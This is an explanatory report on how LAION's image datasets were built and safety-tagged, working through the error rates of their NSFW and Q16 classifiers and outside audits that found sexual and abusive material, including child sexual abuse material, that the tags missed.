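# Safety tags in web-scraped image datasets, their error rates, and the illegal material found in LAION-5B

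## How web-scraped image datasets are built and how tagging errors are counted

A web-scraped image dataset is a large collection of pictures and captions that software has gathered from public web pages. Developers use these datasets to train models that recognize what a picture shows or generate new pictures from written descriptions. Some of the largest open datasets, called link datasets, store each image's web address and caption but not the image itself, so users must download the pictures from the sites that host them. Because the web contains a good deal of pornography and violence, dataset makers often attach a safety tag to each entry, which is a label or score for how likely the image is to be unsafe. Software assigns these tags, sometimes incorrectly. Many of them concern NSFW ("not safe for work") content, which in the datasets of the organization LAION means pornographic or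 sexualized images.

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets and AI models. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, came out in 2022 with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it.

### From web page to dataset entry

A web-scraped image dataset begins with an existing copy of the web, such as Common Crawl's. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives away its archive, which is now more than 10 petabytes. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Each crawl includes metadata files that list the links on each page, including the addresses of images.

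Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they turned this archive into a dataset. Their software searched the metadata for images with alt-text, a short description that a web author can attach to a picture for blind people's screen readers or in case the picture fails to load. It used the alt-text as the caption. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The software discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. A final check that caption and image matched removed around 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving just under 6 billion.

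Alt-text is an unreliable guide to what a picture shows. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of LAION-5B, points out that fewer than 40% of images on the web have any alt-text, and that site owners often write it for search engines. Roughly 140 million pairs in the dataset come from Shopify, where shopkeepers want their products to rank well. Another 72 million come from SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing site that seems to fill in the alt-text automatically from the words on the slides. A safety filter that relied only on captions would be unreliable for the same reasons, and would miss any explicit picture captioned with a bland product name.

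LAION published a table in which each row holds an image's address, caption, height and width, a score for how well the caption matches the image, and scores for NSFW content and watermarks. Schuhmann and colleagues did not keep the raw images, and they do not guarantee that the links will keep working. If a website deletes a picture, later users of the dataset can no longer get it, though earlier users may still have a copy. If LAION removes a row from its table, the picture stays online until the host takes it down. A person who downloads the whole collection, which Schuhmann and colleagues estimate would take ten machines a week, gets copies of whatever the links lead to.

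### CLIP embeddings and cosine similarity

The matching check relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one part for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called a CLIP embedding. In the version LAION used for the check, the list has 512 entries.

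The model is trained on batches of N images and their N captions. Each batch has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both parts of the model so that the embeddings of the real pairs become more similar and those of the other N² − N pairs become less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. After enough training, related content has similar embeddings, whether it is an image or a phrase. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of a cat photo and the words "a photo of a cat", whose embeddings are very similar.

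"Similar" here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0, which means they have no similarity by this measure.

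LAION kept an English pair if its score was at least 0.28, and a pair in another or an unknown language if it was at least 0.26. CLIP rarely gives a picture and a caption a high score, so these cut-offs are not low. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs in the whole dataset above 0.5, and the highest-scoring pictures tended to have the words of the caption printed in them. They also found that 16% of all pairs were within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising it by that much would have removed about 937 million entries. They conclude from this that the content of the images plays no role in which pairs are kept. That slightly overstates the case, because the score does depend on the picture, though only on whether it matches the caption. A pornographic image with an accurate caption therefore passes as easily as any other accurately captioned image.

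The embeddings used to compare images with their captions can also be used for tagging. A dataset maker can compare an image with a list of words for unwanted content, or train a small classifier that takes the embedding as input and outputs an unsafe score. LAION has done both, using a larger version of CLIP for the classifier. Schuhmann and colleagues needed a week on 32 high-end graphics processors to compute the larger embeddings for the full dataset, but every further tag took little computation because it reused the stored embeddings. Since the tagger works from the embedding and not the image itself, it can't reliably distinguish images that differ in some way that matters but have nearly the same embedding.

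### Why software does the tagging, and why unsafe images stay in

Buschek and Thorp calculated that a person who looked at each image in LAION-5B for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years. A large company could in principle hire a few thousand people and finish within months, but one second is not enough to judge a doubtful picture, and LAION's contributors worked without pay. Schuhmann and colleagues call human control at this scale "intractable". People did look at samples, including the small test sets the team used to evaluate its classifiers.

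Schuhmann and colleagues give two reasons for using a classifier to label unsafe images rather than delete them. They wanted to encourage research on dataset curation, which needs the bad material as well as the good, and they held that users should decide what to exclude according to their task. A medical project and a children's app, for example, would exclude different images. The team touches only briefly on a further argument, that every filter removes some harmless images by mistake and a wrong tag is easier to find and undo than a wrong deletion. Illegal content was the exception, and the team reports using CLIP embeddings to filter out such samples.

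The objection to tagging is that it leaves the problem to the dataset's users. A tag has no effect until someone filters by it, and the filtering is only as accurate as the tag. Schuhmann and colleagues asked users to apply the tags "responsibly", warned that filtering by them would not give a truly safe subset, and recommended the dataset for academic research only. Buschek and Thorp call this "a convenient way to avoid responsibility", since the paper doesn't explain what responsible use would be, and they note that companies trained commercial image generators on the data anyway. Both sides have a point, but the objection is stronger for links that anyone can download.

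### Counting the errors

The quality of a tag depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse. The table below shows an invented set of 10,000 images, of which 100 are truly unsafe, meaning that a careful human judge would call them unsafe.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 139 | 9,861 | 10,000 |

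The base rate is the share of all images that are truly unsafe, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of truly unsafe images that the classifier flags, 40 of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of safe images that the classifier flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe, 40 of 139, or about 29%.

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. Here it is (40 + 9,801) / 10,000, or 98.4%, even though the classifier missed 60 of the 100 unsafe images. A program that flagged nothing would reach 99%. When unsafe images are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the safe ones and barely reflects the misses.

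If the invented rates held for a real dataset of 5.85 billion images, about 35 million unsafe images would be tagged safe and about 58 million safe images would be tagged unsafe.

A classifier usually gives each image a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an image counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unsafe images, which raises recall, but it also flags more of the safe ones, which raises the false positive rate. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

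The four quantities also fix how much of a dataset ends up with a flag:

flagged share = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For the table, that is 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0139, or 139 images in 10,000. Most of these are safe images flagged by mistake, so the flagged share is not an estimate of how much unsafe material a dataset holds. This classifier would flag 1% of the images even in a perfectly clean dataset. The formula can also be used to check published figures, because the flagged share must lie between the false positive rate and recall as long as recall is higher. If a dataset maker reports a flagged share below the false positive rate, the error rates do not describe the classifier's behaviour on that dataset, perhaps because the test images were of a different kind or the threshold was different.

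Precision changes with the base rate, the share of images that are unsafe, even if the classifier doesn't change. With recall at 40% and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is about 98% on a test set where half the images are unsafe. It falls to 29% at a base rate of 1% and to about 4% at a base rate of one in a thousand. Test sets often contain a far higher share of unsafe images than the web does, because testers need enough of them to measure recall, so precision measured on such a set does not apply to web data.

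Recall is the hardest of the four to measure in a real dataset, because someone has to search the images that the classifier passed. In the invented example, 60 of those 9,861 images are unsafe, so a reviewer would look through about 164 for each miss. For material a thousand times rarer, the reviewer would look through about 164,000 for each miss. The result also depends on who decides what is unsafe. Two careful judges may well disagree about a swimsuit advertisement or a painted nude, and Schuhmann and colleagues mention "the diverse opinions of different cultures" as a limit on their own tags.

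### Why an NSFW tag does not detect child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of a child or focuses on a child's genitals. This definition is close to the one in *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) by ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children. The guidelines advise against the older term "child pornography", which many laws still use, because it suggests consent and legitimate sexual material. The 2024 United Nations convention on cybercrime also avoids the term and sets the age limit at 18. Possession is a crime in most countries. *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a global review of legislation by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), reports that 10 countries have no law specifically on CSAM and 28 others do not criminalize simple possession.

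An NSFW classifier measures how much an image resembles sexual content. Whether an image is CSAM depends first on the age of the person in it, which the classifier's score does not measure. It can also depend on the image's purpose. ECPAT gives the example of an anatomical photograph of a child, which falls outside the definition in one of the main treaties if it is in a scientific textbook but may fall inside it if it is on a pornographic website. A classifier given only the picture cannot distinguish these two cases. Some countries also prohibit sexualized images of children that show no sexual act, and a tagger built around adult pornography may well give these a low score.

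So the tag cannot reliably separate CSAM from other images. A high score usually indicates legal adult content. If one image in a million were CSAM, and a classifier flagged all of them plus enough other images to reach the flagged share in the table above, only about one flagged image in 14,000 would be CSAM. An image with a low score may still be CSAM, and most dataset makers cannot measure how often the tag misses such images, because the test would require a collection that is illegal to hold.

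Finding CSAM in a dataset takes other methods. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), the Stanford researcher David Thiel combined classifiers and searches for similar images with hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with lists of known illegal images. LAION did not have all of those lists, as far as one of its members knew. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a discussion on the hosting site Hugging Face, the user mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had screened another of its datasets for CSAM. The member answered that an NSFW filter had probably removed what it could, and that catching every example would mean hiring people to review each image.

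## LAION-400M, 2021: tagging images by their similarity to keywords

LAION released its first large dataset, LAION-400M, in August 2021. It contained 413 million English image-caption pairs, each with a simple safety tag based on comparing the image with a list of category words. A year earlier, an audit of two older datasets had shown what unchecked collections of web images can contain.

### The 2020 audit and 80 Million Tiny Images

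Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition models. They ran a ready-made NSFW classifier over a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and averaged its scores within each category. Five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts stood out, with averages between 0.61 and 0.86. They then searched by hand and confirmed 62 images that were pornographic, exposed people's private parts, or came from voyeurs who had photographed women on beaches or up their skirts.

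People made the decisions after the classifier had narrowed the search. Its scores alone would have been a poor guide, because a category of bikini pictures gets a high average score even if nearly all of them are ordinary. The figure of 62 counts only what this search found and is not an estimate for all of ImageNet. Prabhu and Birhane were able to identify women in such pictures with reverse image search engines, and found teachers and medical professionals among them.

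The other dataset was 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University published in 2008. It held 79.3 million images from image search engines, each 32 × 32 pixels. The labels were nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and included racist and misogynistic slurs. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. After the press reported on the audit in the summer of 2020, the dataset's creators withdrew it, apologized and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

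The creators did not try to clean the dataset. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they explained that there were too many images and that people could have trouble recognizing what such small pictures showed. Gizmodo Australia reported that even inspecting the images by hand could not guarantee the removal of everything offensive. LAION-400M appeared the next year and was five times as large.

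### How the tag worked

*LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes software that gathered images and their alt-text from pages Common Crawl had collected between 2014 and 2021. The software kept a pair if the CLIP embeddings of the image and text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. It then compared the image's embedding with the embeddings of a list of category words. The list included words for ordinary kinds of picture, such as "selfie", "illustration" and "landscape", and words that indicated NSFW content, such as "porn" and "sex".

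The tag depended only on the two closest categories. An image got the tag "NSFW" if both were NSFW words, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. The table below applies this rule to three invented images.

| | Closest category | Second closest | Third closest | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | porn, 0.26 | sex, 0.25 | selfie, 0.22 | NSFW |
| Image B | selfie, 0.25 | porn, 0.24 | illustration, 0.20 | UNSURE |
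| Image C | illustration, 0.28 | selfie, 0.27 | porn, 0.26 | UNLIKELY |

Images A and C are equally similar to the word "porn", but they get opposite tags because two harmless categories fit image C slightly better than "porn" does. An explicit drawing or self-portrait could go unflagged this way. The tag also depends on which words are on the list, since more NSFW words make a flag more likely and more harmless categories can push an NSFW word out of the top two.

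The method did not require collecting labelled examples or training a classifier. But unlike the classifier that LAION later trained for LAION-5B, it produced no unsafe score, so users had no threshold to adjust. They could exclude the entries tagged NSFW, with or without those tagged UNSURE.

### The filter for illegal images

LAION left most NSFW images in the dataset with their tags, but it tried to remove illegal ones. For entries tagged NSFW or UNSURE, the software checked the caption and the image embedding for signs that the content concerned minors, and dropped the entry if it found any in either. A similar check removed entries with these tags that seemed to concern animals. The software did not run these checks on entries tagged UNLIKELY.

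Any illegal image that the tag missed therefore stayed in the dataset, however good the later checks were. The share of illegal images that such a filter removes is a product:

share removed = share that the tag flags × share of those that the later checks recognize

If the tag flags 40% of the illegal images and the later checks recognize 90% of those, the filter removes 36% of all the illegal images. Perfect later checks would raise this only to 40%.

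Schuhmann reports that LAION inspected some of the dropped entries, found many harmless ones, and concluded that the filter was "very conservative". Losing harmless images did not matter much, since LAION had far more images than it could process. But inspecting dropped entries can only identify harmless images dropped by mistake, not illegal ones that got through, and a filter that discards many harmless images can still miss most of the illegal ones.

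LAION's engineers did not assume that the filtering had caught everything. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reports that when a researcher asked how LAION handled possible illegal material in LAION-5B, the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". LAION later cited the August 2021 steps as its measures against CSAM and acknowledged that some links to illegal content had still ended up in LAION-5B.

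### LAION's test of 3,456 images

LAION also tested the tag by annotating 3,456 dataset entries and comparing the annotations with the tags. Schuhmann gives the four counts, which fit in a table like the invented example in the previous section.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Truly safe | 73 | 3,371 | 3,444 |
| Total | 77 | 3,379 | 3,456 |

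The tag was right about 3,375 of the 3,456 images (4 unsafe and 3,371 safe), an accuracy of 97.7%. A tag that never flagged anything would have scored 99.7%, because 3,444 of the images were safe. The actual tag caught 4 of the 12 unsafe images, a recall of 33%. Of the 77 images it flagged, 4 were unsafe, a precision of 5%. It wrongly flagged 73 of the 3,444 safe images, a false positive rate of 2.1%.

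The recall figure is very uncertain because only 12 of the images were unsafe. If the tag had caught one more of them, recall would have been 42%. A standard 95% confidence interval, which assumes a random sample, runs from about 10% to 65%. To find 100 unsafe images at the same base rate, LAION would have had to annotate about 28,800 entries, and the recall estimate would still have been uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The false positive rate is much more certain because it is based on thousands of safe images, and its interval runs from 1.7% to 2.7%. Outside researchers have since tested similarity-based filters on other sets of images.

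The test sample came from the finished dataset, after the filter for illegal material had removed some of the flagged entries. Some of the removed entries were probably legal pornography that the tag had correctly flagged, so the tag's recall on the unfiltered images may have been higher than 33%.

Schuhmann also does not explain whether an UNSURE tag counted as a flag. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), a short workshop paper about the dataset, reports that the tag detected less than 1% of images as NSFW, but in LAION's test it flagged 2.2%. A flagged share below 1% is also lower than the false positive rate of 2.1%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same tag on the same kind of images. Perhaps the test counted UNSURE as a flag and the workshop paper did not. If so, excluding only the entries tagged NSFW would have caught at most 4 of the 12 unsafe images.

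Schuhmann describes the tag as "pretty conservative", meaning that it accepted more false positives in order to have fewer misses. Counting UNSURE as a flag may well have reduced the misses compared with a stricter rule, but in the test the tag still missed two unsafe images in three, and it wrongly flagged about one safe image in 50. There were more false positives (73) than misses (8) because the test had 287 times as many safe images as unsafe ones.

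Schuhmann also writes that LAION could improve the tagging, but that the NSFW rate was "low enough (less than 1%) to make this not an issue". The rate in the test was 0.35%, which in a dataset of 413 million entries amounts to about 1.4 million unsafe images, or between 0.7 and 2.5 million allowing for the small sample. By the same calculation, nearly a million of the unsafe images would have passed as safe, and about 8.7 million harmless images would have been flagged. Excluding every flagged entry would have reduced the unsafe share only from 0.35% to 0.24%.

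Whether this is a problem depends on how the dataset is used. A model that learns to match captions with pictures may not perform noticeably worse because one training image in 300 is explicit, and LAION warned that the dataset was uncurated and unsuitable for real products. The percentage is less reassuring to a woman whose picture was included without her consent. An average over the whole dataset also doesn't show how the explicit images are distributed, and within weeks users noticed that some ordinary words brought up many of them.

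### What Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found

LAION ran a public search page that showed the images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to a typed word. Users complained that harmless queries returned pornography and violence. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe followed up on these complaints in *Multimodal datasets*, an audit that appeared in October 2021. They searched the page, as it was on September 12, for words with no sexual meaning, such as simple adjectives, nationalities and names for family members. Even words only weakly connected to women returned images from pornographic websites. Some results showed rape, and others were manipulated pictures of female celebrities.

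These searches showed that the dataset contained such images, but not how common they were. A search page displays the closest matches, so if CLIP associates a nationality with pornography, explicit pictures will come first even if they are rare. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues turned to the dataset's metadata. They downloaded all 32 files and picked out entries whose captions contained one of three words, two ethnic and one religious. Then they counted how many of these entries also had a sexual term in the caption or web address, and looked up LAION's tags for them.

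| Word in the caption | Entries | With a sexual term | Tagged UNLIKELY | Tagged UNSURE | Tagged NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ethnic term | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Religious term | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Second ethnic term | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

The last three columns cover only the entries with a sexual term. Of these 25,201 entries, 59% had the tag UNLIKELY and only 5% had the tag NSFW. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the tags are an unreliable filter.

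These numbers are not a miss rate, though. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which also occur in captions for food and costumes, and a simple text search may also match the "hot" in "photo". Birhane and colleagues call for much more sophisticated methods than their word search. They also found many harmless pictures with obscene captions, for which UNLIKELY would be the correct tag, since LAION's method used only the image. The tag did respond somewhat to explicit content. Depending on the search word, it marked between 21% and 62% of the matching entries as UNSURE or NSFW, compared with 2.2% of images in LAION's own test.

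Still, the audit suggests that entries for some words contain sexual material far more often than the low average rate implies. Sexual terms appeared in a sixth to a third of the entries for these three words, and even if half of those were false alarms, the share would be far above 0.35%. A model trained on the data could learn to associate the words with pornography. UNSURE tags also outnumbered NSFW tags by more than six to one, so anyone who excluded only the entries tagged NSFW would have kept most of the flagged entries.

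Birhane and colleagues recommend filters that check image and text together, like those used for some earlier datasets. Also checking the captions in LAION-400M would have caught many explicit images that the tag missed, but it would also have removed harmless pictures with obscene captions.

Birhane and colleagues also objected to using CLIP at all. In one experiment, they gave it a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The accurate one, which called her an astronaut, scored 0.28, while one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION's cut-off of 0.3 would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the false one. They chose such examples to show how easily they can be made, so the result does not measure how often this happened in the dataset. But the safety tag used the same embeddings, so CLIP's biases could have influenced which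 images it flagged. In its documentation for CLIP, OpenAI advised against using the model for tasks on which nobody had tested it.

Two years before the Stanford investigation, Birhane and colleagues wrote in their audit that some of the images were plainly illegal, including images of sexual abuse, but they gave no count. They asked what rate of such images would be acceptable and pointed out that 0.1% of a billion-image dataset is a million images. The 0.1% is an illustration, not an estimate for LAION-400M. Reviewing the material was hard on them and on the colleagues who helped, causing nausea and headaches. They contrasted this work with how easy the data was to collect. LAION had estimated that every $5,000 in donations would pay for at least another billion entries.

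Despite these problems, Birhane and colleagues did not ask LAION to withdraw the dataset. They cited research showing that three withdrawn image collections, including 80 Million Tiny Images, had remained available through file-sharing sites and modified versions, and that researchers had continued to use them in hundreds of papers. Withdrawal would also have prevented outsiders from studying the problems. They praised LAION for letting people see what such datasets contain, when large companies keep theirs secret. LAION had released the metadata under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and they asked for a stricter one that would limit the data to research.

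### How LAION responded

LAION accepted much of the criticism. In the paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues say the audit was one reason they improved the tagging and added a watermark detector. In an appendix on the dataset's possible harms, they warn that models trained on it could reinforce stereotypes about marginalized groups, and they agree with Birhane and colleagues that the data should be limited to academic work.

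The two groups still disagreed on a question Birhane and colleagues had raised, whether an organization should release a dataset that it cannot clean. LAION's next dataset was 14 times as large, and Schuhmann and colleagues again tagged offensive images instead of removing them. They argued that outside researchers could examine LAION-400M only because it was public, and that the same openness would help people build better filters. The audit is good evidence for their first claim. But openness does not require a larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues had specifically criticized the belief that size makes up for bad data. Later comparisons support that criticism. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a later audit, cites two studies in which a LAION dataset of two billion pairs led to more bias than LAION-400M.

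## LAION-5B, 2022: a trained classifier and its unsafe score

LAION published LAION-5B on March 31, 2022, seven months after LAION-400M. It replaced the older dataset's keyword comparison with a trained classifier that gives each image an unsafe score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), listed in the files as punsafe.

LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. The captions are in English for 2.32 billion pairs and in one of more than 100 other languages for 2.26 billion. The software could not identify the language of the remaining 1.27 billion, often because the caption was just the name of a product or place. Schuhmann and colleagues ran two taggers on the images. Their NSFW classifier tags pornographic or sexualized content, and Q16 tags violence, hate and other harmful content. Both use only the image, which is an advantage because only 40% of the captions are identifiably English.

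### How the classifier turns a picture into a score

LAION wanted all of its tools to be open source, so it trained its own classifier instead of using a commercial one. Schuhmann and colleagues collected training images for five classes, mainly by searching LAION-400M for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for each class. They added paintings and harmless anime-style art to the "drawings" class, and explicit anime-style art to the "hentai" class.

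| Class | Training images | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 369,507 | Safe |
| Drawing | 39,026 | Safe |
| Porn | 207,969 | NSFW |
| Sexy | 37,914 | NSFW |
| Hentai | 28,134 | NSFW |
| Total | 682,550 | |

About 40% of these images were in the NSFW classes. Without the harmless drawings, a classifier could learn to treat any anime-style picture as explicit.

The first model was an EfficientNet, an image-recognition network that works directly from the pixels. It was already trained to recognize ImageNet's categories, and LAION trained it further to sort pictures into the five classes. The team later switched to a much smaller network that works from the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, the larger version of CLIP. Saving computation was probably one reason, since LAION had already computed the embeddings, while an EfficientNet would have had to process billions of pictures.

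The embedding of each picture is a list of 768 numbers. The chip company NVIDIA offers a version of LAION's detector, and its documentation, NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, shows how the network reduces this list to a score. Four layers of weighted sums turn the 768 numbers into 64, then 512, then 256, and finally a single number z. Between layers, the network replaces negative values with zero, which allows it to learn more complicated patterns than one weighted sum could capture. The four layers have about 214,000 adjustable values in total, compared with 428 million in CLIP ViT-L/14 itself. The last step squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

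unsafe score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights so that NSFW examples score close to 1 and safe ones close to 0.

LAION describes the score as the probability that an image is unsafe. Taken literally, that is misleading, because NSFW images were far more common in the training data than on the web. Suppose that the scores were exactly right for a collection in which 40% of the images are NSFW, and that the true share in LAION-5B is 2%. The odds that an image is unsafe then have to shrink in proportion:

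real odds = score / (1 − score) × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.40 / 0.60)

Under these assumptions, an image with a score of 0.5 has a 3% chance of being unsafe. The chance is 22% at a score of 0.9 and 75% at 0.99. The score is still useful for ranking images, but users can't infer an error rate from it. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a guide for people who filter training data with the tool, recommends looking at a sample of scores before setting a threshold.

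### What follows when the training labels come from CLIP

Most training images got their label from the keyword search that had found them, so the network learned from CLIP's classification of what looks pornographic. The network also takes CLIP embeddings as input.

CLIP's mistakes can therefore carry over to the classifier. If CLIP places an explicit picture far from all the NSFW keywords, the search misses it, and the network never trains on it as an NSFW example. If the picture is close to a neutral keyword, it may even enter the training set as a safe example. Harmless pictures can likewise enter as NSFW examples. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes how researchers generated an image that CLIP would match with the phrase "A beautiful landscape". Several of the words closest to that image's embedding were NSFW. The researchers ran a similar check on an ordinary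 web picture of a well-known actress and interpreted the result as a sign of NSFW content in CLIP's training data. If CLIP associates women with sexual content, a classifier built on it may flag harmless pictures of them. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found that such classifiers misflag women more often than men.

A similarity search also favours clear-cut examples, because the pictures closest to a keyword for pornography are likely to be unmistakable. Swimsuit advertisements and medical photographs are less likely to rank near the top for any keyword. The network may therefore have been trained on few borderline images, where the choice of threshold matters most.

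The method still improved on the tag in LAION-400M, which depended on the two closest words on a short list. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn what most pornographic images have in common, even if some of the labels are wrong. Some of the drawings came from other collections, so their labels did not depend on CLIP. The EfficientNet might also have corrected a few of CLIP's errors, because it worked from the pixels. The final classifier was less likely to do so, because it received only the embedding.

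### Q16: tagging violence, hate and other harm

Q16 is named after question 16 in Timnit Gebru and colleagues' questionnaire for documenting datasets. The question asks whether a dataset contains anything that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used CLIP to help dataset makers answer that question. Schramowski later worked on the tagging of LAION-5B.

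The training data came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated on how moral or immoral they seemed. The 962 images rated below 2.5 on average were treated as inappropriate, and the 712 rated above 3.5 as acceptable. Software then adjusted the text prompts that CLIP compares with an image until the two groups were well separated. The best version correctly classified 96.3% of the images held back from training.

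Networks trained on ImageNet instead did worse. With the ResNet50 network design, accuracy was 90.6% for the CLIP version and at most 85% for the ImageNet versions. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that the captions in CLIP's training data had taught it something about what people find offensive. But the test left out the 1,267 images with middling ratings, which would probably have been the hardest to classify, so the 96.3% measures how well Q16 separates the two extremes.

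Schramowski and colleagues designed Q16 to flag too much rather than too little. It flagged about 40,000 of some 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, which a person was supposed to review with the help of automatic captions. At the same rate, it would flag nearly 200 million images in LAION-5B, too many for anyone to review. Schuhmann and colleagues instead summarized the flagged images in the English part in a word cloud based on their captions. Pornography was a main theme, so the two taggers overlap. Weapons, murder, slavery and racism were also common, but so were Halloween costumes, zombies, films and comics.

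Whether flagging a horror film poster is an error depends on the user. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that Q16 may mainly reflect the norms of the people who chose and rated its training images. They also say that asking whether a machine can help people reflect on inappropriate content is arguably "circular", since the machine learned from similar content.

LAION's search page let visitors switch each filter on or off. Q16 was harder to use for people who downloaded the data. Schuhmann and colleagues mention scores for toxic content in their summary of the release, but the image attributes they list include only the NSFW and watermark scores.

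Neither tagger checks captions, which can be hateful even if the picture is harmless. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate speech detector on 12.8 million captions from the English part. It rated about 6% of captions as probably hateful among images with an unsafe score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.24% among the rest. Filtering out the high-scoring images would still leave more than half of the hateful captions, because so few images score that high. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures. The detector also makes mistakes, so the percentages are rough. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering by both image and text.

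### The published error rates

LAION's most detailed published error rates are for the EfficientNet, which did not produce the released score. Schuhmann and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images from each of the five classes, after checking the labels by hand. It flagged 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones.

Three of the five classes were NSFW, so the test had about 3,000 NSFW and 2,000 safe images. The model therefore missed about 106 NSFW images and wrongly flagged about 159 safe ones, for an accuracy of 94.7%. Precision was also about 95%, but only because 60% of the test images were NSFW. If 2% had been NSFW, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 20%. On 5,000 hand-labelled images from *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of AI-generated images, the EfficientNet's recall was still 97%, but its precision was only 32%.

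The test may also have been easier than real use. Its images probably came from the same keyword searches as the training images. If so, the test set contained few explicit pictures that CLIP fails to recognize, and checking the labels by hand would not have added any.

Romain Beaumont's announcement of LAION-5B (2022) gives only an accuracy figure for the small network that produced the released score. The network scored 0.961 on a balanced set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, which is about 117 errors. A version that used embeddings from a smaller CLIP model scored 0.960, or about three more errors, so the larger CLIP model made no measurable difference on this test.

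An accuracy figure does not show how many of the 117 errors were misses and how many were false alarms. If "balanced" means 1,500 images of each kind, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe images that pass:

0.961 = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

This simplifies to recall = 0.922 + false positive rate. The classifier could have flagged every unsafe image along with 7.8% of the safe ones, or it could have flagged no safe images and missed 7.8% of the unsafe ones. These two classifiers would perform very differently on a dataset in which almost all images are safe. Birhane and colleagues criticize using accuracy as the only measure. They recommend that dataset makers publish the raw scores, as LAION did, along with an evaluation of what different thresholds remove.

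The description of the test set is also unclear. LAION writes that it chose the test images to represent the dataset well, but half of them are unsafe, which does not match the proportion in the full dataset. Perhaps LAION meant that the images represent the variety within the safe and unsafe groups, or was referring mainly to the watermark detector, which the same sentence also covers.

### What the 3% flagged share implies

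At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier marks 2.9% of the English part as unsafe, 3.3% of the part in other languages and 3% of the rest. The total is 176 million images, or about 3% of the dataset.

This is too low for the EfficientNet's false positive rate of 7.96%. At that rate, even a dataset without a single unsafe image would get 466 million flags. Solving the formula for the flagged share gives an impossible result:

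base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.03 − 0.0796) / (0.9645 − 0.0796) = −5.6%

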